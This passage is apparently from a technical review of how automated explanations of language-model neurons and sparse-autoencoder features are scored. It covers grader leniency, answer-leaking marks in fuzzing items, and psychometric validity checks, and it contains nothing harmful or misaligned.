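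The largest recent study, Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), covers more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 features. They argue that a plain average over features hides problems in the few that matter most, so they ranked features by dominance, the average share of an SAE's total activation that a feature accounts for. For each feature, a grader used only the explanation to order sets of three texts, one each with high, medium and low activation, and would get the order right one time in six by guessing.

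The grader succeeded 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the rest. It did worse on the dominant quarter in 65 percent of the SAEs. Zhang and Wang conclude that many SAEs seem monosemantic by existing scores but are polysemantic in their dominant features, which matter most.

That conclusion is stronger than this evidence allows. Even if a feature has only one meaning, its explanation can fail the ranking task because it doesn't indicate how strong the activations are. Zhang and Wang acknowledge in an appendix that predicting activations doesn't show how many concepts a feature encodes. Explanations of the lowest-scoring dominant features often mentioned XML tags and attributes, which sounds more like one narrow subject than a mixture. The explainer's instructions also limited it to 15 words, but this probably doesn't account for the gap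 between dominant and other features. A 60-word limit gave it more room to list several meanings, yet the gap was 4.8 points, compared with 4.5 at 15 words.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. On six SAEs, it ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on which models wrote the explanations and ranked the texts. The gap appeared in 75 percent of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B but in only 42 to 50 percent of those for three Qwen3 models, which is no more than one would expect if dominance made no difference.

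Zhang and Wang have more direct evidence from SAEs trained on artificial data with 128 known concepts. In 71 of 105 SAEs, dominant features were significantly less tied to a single concept than the others. In a second test, they scored how far each feature's activity stayed within one concept, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (entirely). Dominant features averaged about 0.09 and the rest about 0.11. The difference is consistent but small, and neither group came close to one concept per feature.

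### Whether the unit, the explanation or the grader is at fault

A low simulation score could mean that the unit is polysemantic, that the explainer missed a simple pattern, or that the grader misapplied a good explanation. *FADE*, the set of metrics by Puri and colleagues that includes purity, was designed to help find out which. It has four measures:

- Clarity: A model writes new texts from the description, and the score depends on whether they activate the unit more than random natural texts do.
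- Responsiveness: A grader rates natural texts for the concept, and the score depends on whether texts with the concept have higher activations than texts without it.
- Purity: This uses the same ratings as responsiveness but gives much more weight to unrelated texts among the highest activations.
- Faithfulness: Researchers scale the unit's activation up or down while the model writes, and the score depends on how much more often the concept appears in the output.

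Clarity and responsiveness are both computed as $|2 \cdot AUC - 1|$, which is 0 when the activations don't separate the two groups of texts and 1 when they separate them completely. Faithfulness is $(R_{max}-R_0)/(1-R_0)$, where $R_0$ is the share of outputs containing the concept when the unit is set to zero and $R_{max}$ is the largest share at any setting. If the share never rises, faithfulness is 0. An increase from 10 to 28 percent gives 0.2.

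An invented case shows why both responsiveness and purity are needed. Of 1,000 texts, ten contain the named concept, ten others activate the unit even more strongly because of a second, unnamed concept, and the remaining 980 activate it less than either group. A text with the named concept outranks a text without it 99 percent of the time, so responsiveness is 0.98. But purity is only 0.33, because the ten strongest activations all come from the unnamed concept.

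Puri and colleagues diagnose four SAE features this way.

| Feature | Scores | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "under someone's belt", described as "belt" | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The description is close but not specific enough |
| Described as responding to "each" | Lower clarity and purity | The feature is also active on many unrelated words |
| Described by its main concept | Low purity | The feature is polysemantic |
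| Described too broadly | Low responsiveness and purity | The description covers too much |

The third diagnosis doesn't establish whether the problem lies in the unit or the description. Puri and colleagues allow a feature to encode entirely unrelated topics as long as its description names them all. A fuller description would then raise purity without any change to the unit. Low purity shows that the description and the unit don't match, and researchers have to try other descriptions to find out whether the mismatch can be fixed.

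The measures also depend on the model that rates the texts. GPT-4o mini, the main grader in these experiments, agreed with GPT-4o on 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o judged to lack the concept, 79 percent of those that clearly had it, and 45 percent of the partial cases. Discarding the partial cases avoids some of these disagreements. To test whether the grader is at fault, researchers can change only the grader and keep the unit, description and texts the same. They can then keep the grader fixed and try many descriptions, including lists. If one of them scores well on fresh texts, the first description was the problem. If none does, the unit may be polysemantic, or it may have a simple pattern that every explainer missed, like the neuron that counts sentences.

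*FADE* also shows that simulation scores are a poor guide to which neurons are monosemantic. Puri and colleagues took Choi and colleagues' descriptions of Llama neurons and compared the top tenth by simulation score with the whole sample. The top tenth was only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and it was worse on purity. Using the simulation score to pick out monosemantic neurons would have worked slightly worse than choosing at random.

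### Changing the unit or changing the explanation

One response to polysemantic neurons is to explain sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead. Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 neurons with 1,000 SAE features from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average purity was 0.61 for neurons and 0.69 for SAE features, while average clarity was 0.67 for neurons and 0.57 for features. So the features' strong activations were somewhat more specific, but the features were harder to describe precisely enough to write texts that activate them. Quadrupling the number of features to about 65,000 lowered clarity from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE splits concepts so finely that the explainer has trouble describing the differences. Higher scores for SAE features are also weaker evidence about the model than they seem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics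 Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings such scores don't distinguish a trained network from a random one.

The other response is to keep the unit and describe more of what it does. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, argue that a single-pass explainer can't capture a neuron with several meanings, and use several cooperating models instead. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, collect 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of a unit's activations, sort them into five clusters by similarity, and have a model describe each cluster. They count the unit as monosemantic if the five descriptions are alike. A GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labeled "possibly monosemantic" got descriptions as different as quantities and indefinite articles.

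Kopf and colleagues scored a description by having a model write ten texts based on it, then using AUC to measure how well the unit's activations separated these texts from 1,000 random ones.

| Units | One description | Average of the five | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
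| Gemma SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Taking the best of five descriptions raises the scores of neurons considerably, but part of the gain is luck. With ten texts per description, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.09, so the best of five equally good descriptions would score about 0.11 above their average by chance. That is roughly half of the gain for neurons and could be all of it for SAE features. The formula also gives no credit for ties, which may lower the scores of SAE features because their activations are often exactly zero.

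The average score of the five descriptions is also a better measure of a list than the best score, because if all five meanings are real, texts written from any of them should activate the unit. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the average matches the single description's score, which suggests that the extra descriptions are about as accurate as the usual explanation. A list should cover more of the unit's activity than a single description does, but this test can't detect that because it uses only texts written from the descriptions. Measuring coverage would require collecting natural texts that activate the unit and counting how many fit at least one description.

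A list should also give the strength of each meaning, since naming a weaker meaning without its strength can lower the simulation score. In the earlier example with activations of 10 and 3, giving the simulator both strengths would raise the score from 0.88 to 1. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) keeps this information by modeling graded activations instead of reducing them to on or off. Huang and colleagues doubted that ordinary language was the right medium for explanations and, in a passage that Atkinson and Feucht quote, suggested that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better.

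Which response is better depends on what people want to do with the unit. A list is enough for someone who wants to know what a neuron does, and it avoids training a new set of units that may have faults too. But a list doesn't help anyone who has to interpret a single activation. Suppose a unit is equally active on deception and on recipes, and recipes are 99 times as common in a model's conversations. An explanation that names both could have a simulation score of 1, but if a monitor used the unit to detect deception, only one alarm in a hundred would involve deception. The monitor would need separate units for the two, or a second check on the text itself.

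Lists are still needed with SAE features, as the feature for both kinds of cookie shows. For any unit with more than one known meaning, researchers should report the score along with each meaning's share of the activations on ordinary text. In the example, the shares would be 99 percent for recipes and 1 percent for deception.

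## Bias in the grader and in the test items

Every score described so far relies on a language model to make predictions or judge texts. If that model applies descriptions too generously, or if the test items contain hints about the right answers, scores will change for reasons unrelated to how well an explanation fits its unit. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant variance. Repeating the test won't reveal a hint that is present every time.

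### Lenient and severe graders

In psychology, a rater effect is the influence an examiner has on the marks of a test. Some examiners mark everyone leniently or severely, and some favor essays written in a style they are used to. If one examiner marks the whole class, leniency doesn't change the pupils' ranking, but a preference for one style does.

These effects work differently in explanation scoring, because the grader usually uses the explanation to predict where the unit is active instead of marking the explanation itself. The score depends on the accuracy of those predictions. If a simulator adds 2 to every prediction, its correlation with the actual activations doesn't change. In detection, a lenient grader accepts too many texts as activating. Suppose one grader accepts 95 percent of the activating texts and rejects 60 percent of the inactive ones, while a severe grader accepts 60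 percent and rejects 95 percent. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.775, but with 50 activating and 20 inactive texts, their plain accuracies are 0.85 and 0.70.

Puri and colleagues had several models rate the same texts for the same concepts and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's.

| Grader | Agreement on texts where GPT-4o found no sign of the concept | Agreement on texts where GPT-4o clearly found it |
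|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 79% |

Llama 3.3 70B seems more lenient than GPT-4o mini, because it found the concept more often in both groups of texts. GPT-4o can make mistakes too, so the table doesn't show which of them is right. Leniency has a large effect when concepts are rare. GPT-4o found no sign of the concept in about 243,000 texts and clearly found it in about 20,000. An 11 percent disagreement rate in the first group amounts to about 27,000 texts, more than the whole second group, although many of these may be "partly" ratings, which the researchers discard.

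### Changing the grader

Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations of SAE features to three graders. The table shows the median scores.

| Grader | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Replacing the 70B grader with the 8B one lowered the median fuzzing score by 0.06, twice the difference the same researchers found between SAEs with 16,000 and 131,000 features. If two papers use different graders, a difference this large between their SAEs' scores may come from the graders alone. Using the 8B model as the explainer instead of the grader also gave medians of 0.70 for fuzzing and detection, so one cannot tell from a low score whether the explainer or the grader is weak.

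EleutherAI found that scores from smaller and larger graders were correlated, and suggested that researchers could estimate a curve to convert between them. The curve would correct for a grader that is consistently worse, but wouldn't help where graders rank explanations differently.

Newer graders from different companies still disagree fairly often. In *From Input to Output* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol regraded hypotheses about 250 SAE features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already graded, using the same evidence and rules. The two models agreed on pass or fail in 87.1 percent of cases for one score and 80.4 percent for another. These figures are hard to interpret without the pass rates, because two graders that each passed 80 percent of hypotheses at random would agree 68 percent of the time.

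### Explainers and graders from the same family

Researchers often use the same model as explainer and grader, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. A grader might do better with explanations from a related model because the two models use words in the same way. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for neuron explanations, so the evidence for it comes from studies of language models that judge other kinds of text.

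Research on whether LLM judges favor models related to them is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to answers from their own model family, but Llama and Mistral judges don't. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), replacing a Gemini judge with a Claude judge slightly lowered Gemini models' ratings on various personality traits and slightly raised Claude models' ratings, both relative to GPT models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports self-preference for most pairs of related judges and generators, but *AgentHallu* (2026) found that a GPT-5 judge didn't favor GPT-5's explanations of why AI agents had made mistakes. Judges may also respond to style. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests seven surface cues, including length, tone and added citations.

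These judges rate an answer directly, so a preference for its style can raise the rating. In detection or simulation, a grader's preference for an explanation affects the score only if it changes the grader's predictions. Bias toward familiar style is therefore probably weaker in explanation scoring than in ordinary judging. Shared understanding between explainer and grader could still affect the score. For example, a related grader may be more likely to agree with the explainer about whether "words about movement" includes "travel" and "delivery". This agreement would be a real advantage if the grader were the intended reader, but the score would overstate how useful the explanation is to a human auditor.

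Testing for a family effect requires at least two explainers and two graders. Suppose explanations from model A score 0.04 higher than those from model B when a model from A's family grades them, and 0.02 lower when a model from B's family does. A's explanations then score 0.01 higher on average, and the family effect shifts the difference by 0.03 in either direction. Van der Ben and colleagues compared explanations from Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, but Gemini Flash graded both, so the quality of the explanations can't be separated from a family effect in their results.

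### Broad descriptions

Puri and colleagues write that simulation tends to favor broad, high-level explanations. Many scores fail to detect when a description is too broad, and one broad description may also fit many units. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examines labels that human experts wrote for 722 SAE features in two small models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the most common label, "plural nouns", to 101 features.

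Picking one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, because 2 to the power of 9.5 is about 722. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features. Detection can't reveal this, because the grader never has to tell one feature from another. Two features with the same label that are active on the same texts get the same score from the same predictions.

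The paper suggests dividing a detection score by the number of features that share the label. The label "plural nouns" is shared by 101 features, so a score of 0.95 would fall below 0.01. That seems too harsh, because the features come from two models and several layers, and many of them may really respond to plural nouns. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by adding an unnecessary word to each label. The study used only human labels and ran no grader, so it doesn't show how often automated explainers give the same label to several features.

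### Marks that give away the answer

Chen studied bias in the test items by asking how well a simple rule could score without using the explanation or the words of each text. The rule uses only traces of how the software built the items, such as the number of marked tokens.

The largest test used fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. In each run, a grader sees 20 texts that activate an SAE feature and five that don't, all with some tokens marked. In activating texts, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the text's peak. In each inactive text, it marks the average number of active tokens per activating text, rounded up. This average includes active tokens below the 30 percent threshold, so inactive texts usually have more marks.

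Suppose every activating text has one token with an activation of 10, one with 2 and one with 1. The software marks only the token with an activation of 10. It marks three tokens in each inactive text, because the average number of active tokens is three. A grader can then answer every item correctly by counting the marks.

On 500 randomly chosen features from GPT-2 Small, activating texts had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones had 3.6. Chen's main rule accepts a text unless it has exactly the number of marks that inactive texts have. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had graded the same runs. The comparison favors the rule, because Chen supplied the number of marks in inactive texts. Chen then found two rules that don't need this number and tested them on 500 new features.

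| Accept a text if | First 500 features | 500 new features |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't have the inactive texts' number of marks (the rule is told this number) | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| It has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| Its marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 |
| The language model accepts it | 0.838 | 0.844 |

On 27 runs from the larger Gemma 2 2B, the rule given the number scored 0.981, while the language models scored 0.794. The other two rules weren't clearly better than the language models on these runs.

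The position of the marks also hints at the answer. The software restarts its random number generator from the same seed for each inactive text, so the marks land in the same places and almost never on the middle token, where activating texts nearly always have one. Accepting every text with a marked middle token gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. By default, the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software, delphi, marks the same token position in every inactive text, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Detection avoids these problems because its texts have no marks.

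Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by rerunning the scoring software without the grader. The software shuffles the items into an order that depends on the seed and the number of marks. The reconstructed order matched the stored order in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

### Whether graders used the marks

These rules show that a grader could have scored 0.838 without reading the explanations, but the graders mostly seem to have read them. Neither of the two main graders was less likely to accept an activating text for having as many marks as the inactive texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept activating texts whose middle token was unmarked, so it may have used the marks' position. Some of those texts may have been harder to judge, but Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear difference on the same texts.

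Chen then rebuilt the items so that both groups had the same pattern of marks, and ran graders on both versions. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, about the same as guessing. Llama 3.1 70B's score, originally 0.861, changed by only 0.001. Gemma 3 27B, which replaced the discontinued Gemini model, scored 0.028 higher without the hints, so it can't have been relying on them for its score. That result is less certain because a quarter of its responses were unusable.

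Paulo and colleagues had earlier given their grader random explanations, and its median score was 0.51 for both fuzzing and detection. A grader that only counted marks would have scored equally well with any explanation.

### Position and order in simulation

Neuronpedia's stored texts for the GPT-2 features are 17-token windows, cut so that the strongest activation is usually in the middle. A simulator that always predicted 1 for the middle token and 0 elsewhere would score 0.89 if 20 such texts had exactly that pattern of activations and five inactive texts had only zeros. Chen found that this simulator scores 0.732 on average on the real texts.

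To see how a real grader performs without this hint, Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Chen cut 64-token windows from web text so that the strongest activation fell at a random position, and added some windows drawn at random. Always predicting the middle token scored 0.003 on these windows. Jev averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations taken from other features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were clearly using the explanations.

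Centering doesn't explain why Jev's score differs from the 0.478 it had received on Neuronpedia's texts. When Chen varied length and centering separately, shorter windows raised Jev's score by 0.084 and centering lowered it by 0.006. Longer windows may be harder because they contain more tokens that the simulator can wrongly mark as active.

OpenAI's top-and-random scoring sets from 2023 have a different weakness. A simulator can score fairly well on them by working out which texts are active. Chen scored a prediction that gives every token its text's true average activation. It averaged 0.288 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The comparison isn't fair, because the first prediction uses the true activations. But the files also list the five top texts first, and predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for the rest scores 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see that order,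 so it couldn't have used it.

### Splitting a correlation in two

Knowing which texts activate a unit is a legitimate part of explaining it. An explanation that says "legal documents" deserves credit for that, even if it doesn't identify the exact tokens. The trouble is that the simulation score combines this with skill at finding the right tokens within a text. Chen separates the two with a standard formula:

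$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-v)(1-u)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{vu}$$

The first term is the within-text part and the second is the between-text part. $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between the true and simulated activations after subtracting their averages within each text, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' true and simulated averages. $v$ is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between texts, and $u$ is the same share for the simulated activations.

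Suppose there are two texts of three tokens each, with true activations of 2, 8, 2 in the first and 0, 0, 0 in the second. Half of the variance is between the texts. The table compares three simulations.

| Simulated activations | What the simulator gets right | Within-text part | Between-text part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 and 0, 0, 0 | The text | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0, 6, 0 and 0, 6, 0 | The position | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
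| 0, 6, 0 and 0, 0, 0 | Both | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The first simulation scores fairly well without distinguishing any token from its neighbors. The second always predicts the middle token, and its whole score comes from the within-text part. A high within-text score therefore doesn't prove understanding either, and researchers have to remove the position hint before they use the split.

On the randomly cut windows, 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from distinguishing tokens within texts. On the 400 OpenAI neurons, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 scored 0.160, but 0.027 of the 0.037 difference came from distinguishing between texts, so Jev was only slightly better at finding the right tokens. Chen's published averages suggest that GPT-4 also earned most of its score, roughly 0.13, by distinguishing tokens within texts, even though it scored lower than the prediction based on text averages.

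### Whether the hints change rankings

A hint that raises every score equally would make explanations look better than they are without changing their ranking. Chen compared Jev's rankings of 49 features on Neuronpedia's texts and on the randomly cut windows, and found a correlation of 0.73. The ranking on Neuronpedia's texts had a correlation of 0.51 with the scores from always predicting the middle token. Layout and score are therefore related, but the test didn't show that layout had distorted the ranking.

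It is unclear whether the test could have detected a distortion. When Chen deliberately added a position hint to other texts, Jev's scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so there was no reordering to detect. The test did not show any harm, but Chen warns against concluding that there was none.

Chen also checked the difference in fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues had reported between SAEs with 131,000 and 16,000 features. The larger SAE's published score was 0.03 higher, but the counting rule scored 0.028 lower on it. A grader that counted marks would therefore have made the reported difference smaller. When Llama 3.1 70B graded the texts, giving both groups the same pattern of marks changed the difference by only 0.004. However, this grader didn't reproduce the published difference with either set of marks.

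The hints may matter more for graders that researchers train on such items. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. A version trained without explanations still scored 0.438. Some of that score may come from learning which words tend to activate features in general. On the randomly cut windows, the version trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

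### Controls for graders and items

The simplest control is to report, beside every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. If counting marks is enough to pass a test, comparing scores with guessing is misleading. A fuzzing score of 0.84 looks good against the 0.5 expected from guessing, but unimpressive if the rule scores 0.97. Researchers should choose the rules in advance or test them on new units, because the best of many rules will look good partly by luck.

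A second control shuffles the explanations, so that the grader sees the same texts with explanations that belong to other units. Chen accepts a score as evidence about an explanation only if the real explanation beats the best rule that uses no explanation and the shuffled explanation does not beat it. This control showed that two graders, both open models of the same kind as Jev, weren't working. They scored about 0 on the OpenAI neurons and did no better with the real explanations than with shuffled ones.

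Shuffling explanations between units doesn't reveal every bias in the grader. A grader might use the explanation to find the right topic and then use the position of the marks to settle doubtful cases. Its score would fall sharply with a shuffled explanation, but its score with the real one would still be too high. Real explanations also outscore shuffled ones easily, since most shuffled explanations are about something completely different. Taking them from similar units would be a stricter test, although shuffling would change nothing if both units had the same label, such as "plural nouns".

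It is better to remove hints from the items where possible. For fuzzing, researchers can copy the marks from each activating text to the same positions in an inactive text of the same length. Both groups then have the same patterns of marks, so any rule that uses only the marks has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Matching only the average number of marks would not be enough. In EleutherAI's 2024 description of fuzzing, every wrongly marked text gets the average number of marks. If half of the correctly marked texts have one mark and half have three, every wrongly marked text has two, and a grader can still separate the groups perfectly by counting marks.

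For simulation, researchers should cut each text randomly so that the strongest activation can be anywhere in it. This doesn't remove the difference between active and inactive texts, so they should also report the within-text part of the score. When they recompute activations, they need to include the special token that normally begins a text. For GPT-2, Chen's recomputed activations had a median correlation with Neuronpedia's of 0.98 with the token and 0.08 without it.

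These changes to the items don't correct for a lenient or weak grader. Researchers can check for this by having a second grader from another company score a sample of the same explanations on the same texts. If the two graders rank the explanations differently, the score depends partly on the grader. A paper that compares explainers or SAEs should then report both sets of results.

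## Whether different measures agree and tell different things apart

If two graders from different companies rank explanations in the same order, the score doesn't depend much on the grader. But both graders could be measuring something other than the quality of the explanations. Psychologists check for this problem by testing two properties. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs agree much less, and that a measure gives different scores to cases that differ in the construct.

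### The multitrait-multimethod table

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske used one table to check both whether different measures of the same construct agree and whether measures can tell different constructs apart. To fill in the table, researchers measure at least two constructs by at least two methods, then correlate every set of scores with every other.

Suppose researchers want to know how readable 200 units are. Input readability is how easily someone can name what a unit responds to. Output readability is how easily someone can name what the unit makes the model more likely to write. People and a language model each rate every unit for both. The correlations in this table are invented.

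| | People, input | People, output | Model, input | Model, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, input | (0.90) | | | |
| People, output | 0.20 | (0.88) | | |
| Model, input | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.93) | |
| Model, output | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.70 | (0.92) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which should be the highest in the table. The 0.60 and 0.55 are correlations between people and the model on the same construct, and they should also be high. The 0.15 and 0.25 should be the lowest, because both the construct and the method differ.

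The remaining correlations are between different constructs measured by the same method. For people, this correlation is 0.20, so they treat input and output readability as different things. For the model, it is 0.70, which is higher than either of its correlations with people. The model's ratings of a unit's input predict its own ratings of the unit's output better than they predict people's ratings of the input. The model may be giving high ratings to any list of familiar words. Someone who saw only the 0.60 correlation might have accepted the model as a substitute for human raters.

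### Agreement for the wrong reason

Researchers often use one grader for several explanation scores, so the scores share a method. Suppose 30 percent of the variance in both detection and fuzzing scores comes from the quality of the explanation, 30 percent from how well the grader knows the topic, and 40 percent from errors that affect only one score. If the same grader produces both scores, they correlate at 0.6, and half of that comes from the grader's knowledge. With two graders whose knowledge is unrelated, the correlation drops to 0.3.

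Shared texts have a similar effect. If a set of texts contains no near misses, an explanation that is too broad will score too high on every measure that uses those texts, and the measures will agree.

Low correlations can mislead too, because unreliable measures correlate weakly with everything. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a multitrait-multimethod table that compares language models' answers to a new personality questionnaire with their answers to a standard one. The largest of the 25 correlations has an absolute value of 0.53, and none is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper interprets this as consistent with the questionnaires measuring different traits, but a sample of only 25 models could easily miss a moderate correlation. The paper interprets its comparison with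 human observers' ratings of the models' behavior more cautiously. Those ratings had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, which by the paper's calculation capped the observable correlation at between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait.

### A simulation score beside human ratings

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied measurement theory to scores like these in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. They compared more than a dozen automated measures on 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

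One measure of readability is a simulation score with GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator. Others need no grader. They calculate how similar the tokens that most activate a unit are, or the tokens it most promotes in the output, using the model's own numerical representation of its vocabulary. For example, one SAE feature is active on "north", "west" and "eastern" and promotes "ward", "bound" and "coast", so both its inputs and its outputs are easy to read.

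The remaining measures are for what Li and colleagues call faithfulness, which is how much the model's output changes when they change the unit. (*FADE* uses the same word for something narrower.) One way to change a unit is to remove it. If $h$ is the layer's activity and $v$ is the unit's direction, the altered activity is

$$h' = h - \frac{v^T h}{v^T v}\,v$$

which is the closest point to $h$ at which the unit's activation is zero. The other way is to push the activity slightly in the direction $v$. The researchers then record the change in the model's loss, in its whole distribution over next tokens, or in its score for a single token.

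Li and colleagues computed every measure twice and checked its consistency across ten batches of text. They set 0.9 as the minimum acceptable reliability, and four measures fell below it. One of these was the simulation score, the only one that changed noticeably when they ran it again. They suggest that this came from randomness in how GPT-4 Turbo generates text.

Three people then rated each unit's input and output readability from 1 to 5. They agreed well, putting nearly nine out of ten pairs of units in the same order. The table uses rank correlations, which compare only the order of the units, to show how closely the automated measures matched these ratings.

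| Automated measure | Human ratings of input | Human ratings of output |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation score | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of input tokens, by angle | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of input tokens, by distance | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Similarity of output tokens, by angle | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of output tokens, by distance | 0.21 | 0.76 |

The simulation score's ordinary correlations are 0.70 and 0.12. Li and colleagues recommend the angle-based measure over the simulation score because it is cheaper and agrees better with people. It is much cheaper, as one simulation score cost them about a dollar. But on input readability the two measures agree with people about equally well, with the simulation score slightly ahead on ordinary correlation (0.70 to 0.68) and slightly behind on rank correlation.

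Psychologists usually reserve the 0.9 standard for decisions about individual people, so failing it is also less serious than it sounds. A simulation score that was more consistent when repeated would probably have agreed more closely with the raters.

The raters judged each unit from its tokens, not from GPT-4's explanation. The 0.70 correlation is therefore between the accuracy of an explanation and the understandability of a unit, which are different constructs. The two should be related, because a unit that people easily understand should be easier to explain. But part of the correlation may come from mixing neurons with SAE features, since Li and colleagues found that SAE features did better on every measure they compared. Even if two measures were unrelated within each group, a difference of one standard deviation between the groups' averages on both measures would produce a pooled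 correlation of 0.20.

Because the correlation is only 0.12, a high simulation score gives almost no indication of whether people could name what the unit does to the output. Discriminant validity requires this if the score is supposed to be about inputs. The low correlation is a problem only for someone who reads the label "deception" as a description of what the unit makes the model do.

### Readability and effect on the output

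Li and colleagues also published a multitrait-multimethod table of the measures that passed the reliability tests. Measures of faithfulness had an average correlation of about 0.5 with each other and correlations of 0.0 to 0.3 with measures of readability. Easily readable units are therefore not much more likely than others to have a large effect on the output.

This range doesn't appear to include the simulation score, which the researchers removed before this part of the analysis, so it probably isn't evidence that simulation scores don't measure effect. Every readability measure in the table compares tokens and every faithfulness measure alters the model, so the two constructs have no method in common. Some of the low correlations could therefore come from the difference in method.

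The comparison between input and output readability is better designed, because the same calculation produces both scores. The two scores correlated with each other at less than 0.15, while the angle-based versions correlated at 0.70 and 0.80 with people's ratings of the same construct. This is close to the pattern that Campbell and Fiske recommended. But measures of the same construct can still disagree. The distance-based measure uses the same input tokens and numerical representations as the angle-based one, yet its correlation with people's input ratings was only 0.26.

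Results were similar for other layers and for GPT-2 Small, but all of these models are tiny. Nobody seems to have built a complete table for explanation scores, in which people and a language model each measure both an explanation's accuracy and the unit's effect, using separate texts.

### How far simulation, detection and fuzzing agree

The best evidence on agreement among the scores comes from Paulo and colleagues, who scored 800 explanations of SAE features from Gemma 2 9B in five ways. They used simulation, detection and fuzzing, plus two scores that don't involve asking a grader questions. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each text into lists of numbers, then checks whether activating texts are closer to the explanation than inactive ones are. Surprisal scoring checks whether a language model predicts activating texts better when given the explanation.

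The table gives rank correlations. The last row comes from a separate comparison with human ratings of 81 explanations.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | | | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | | |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 | |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

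The scoring methods fall into two groups whose members agree with each other: fuzzing and simulation, which depend on finding the right tokens, and detection, embedding and surprisal, which depend only on finding the right texts. Simulation and detection scores correlate at just 0.44, so researchers who replace one method with the other to save money also change what they measure.

Llama 3.1 70B produced the fuzzing, detection and simulation scores, but this shared grader doesn't seem to be the main reason they agree. Detection correlates at 0.71 with embedding scores, which come from a different model. Paulo and colleagues also repeated the simulations for 100 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping Llama's fuzzing and detection scores. If the shared grader explained much of the agreement, the correlations should have dropped, but simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to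 0.75 and its correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. Claude may be a more accurate simulator than Llama, which would hide a small grader effect but probably not a large one.

The scores also share their explanations and texts, which may matter more. Given the reliabilities that van der Ben and colleagues measured across draws on Pythia, fuzzing and detection scores could not correlate above about 0.25 if their errors were unrelated. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73. They used ten times as many texts per feature, which should make the scores more reliable, but they also computed both scores from the same explanation, so an unusually bad explanation would lower both. The 0.73 is good evidence that fuzzing and detection agree about explanations, but it doesn't show that they would agree about which features are interpretable if someone wrote a separate explanation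 for each score.

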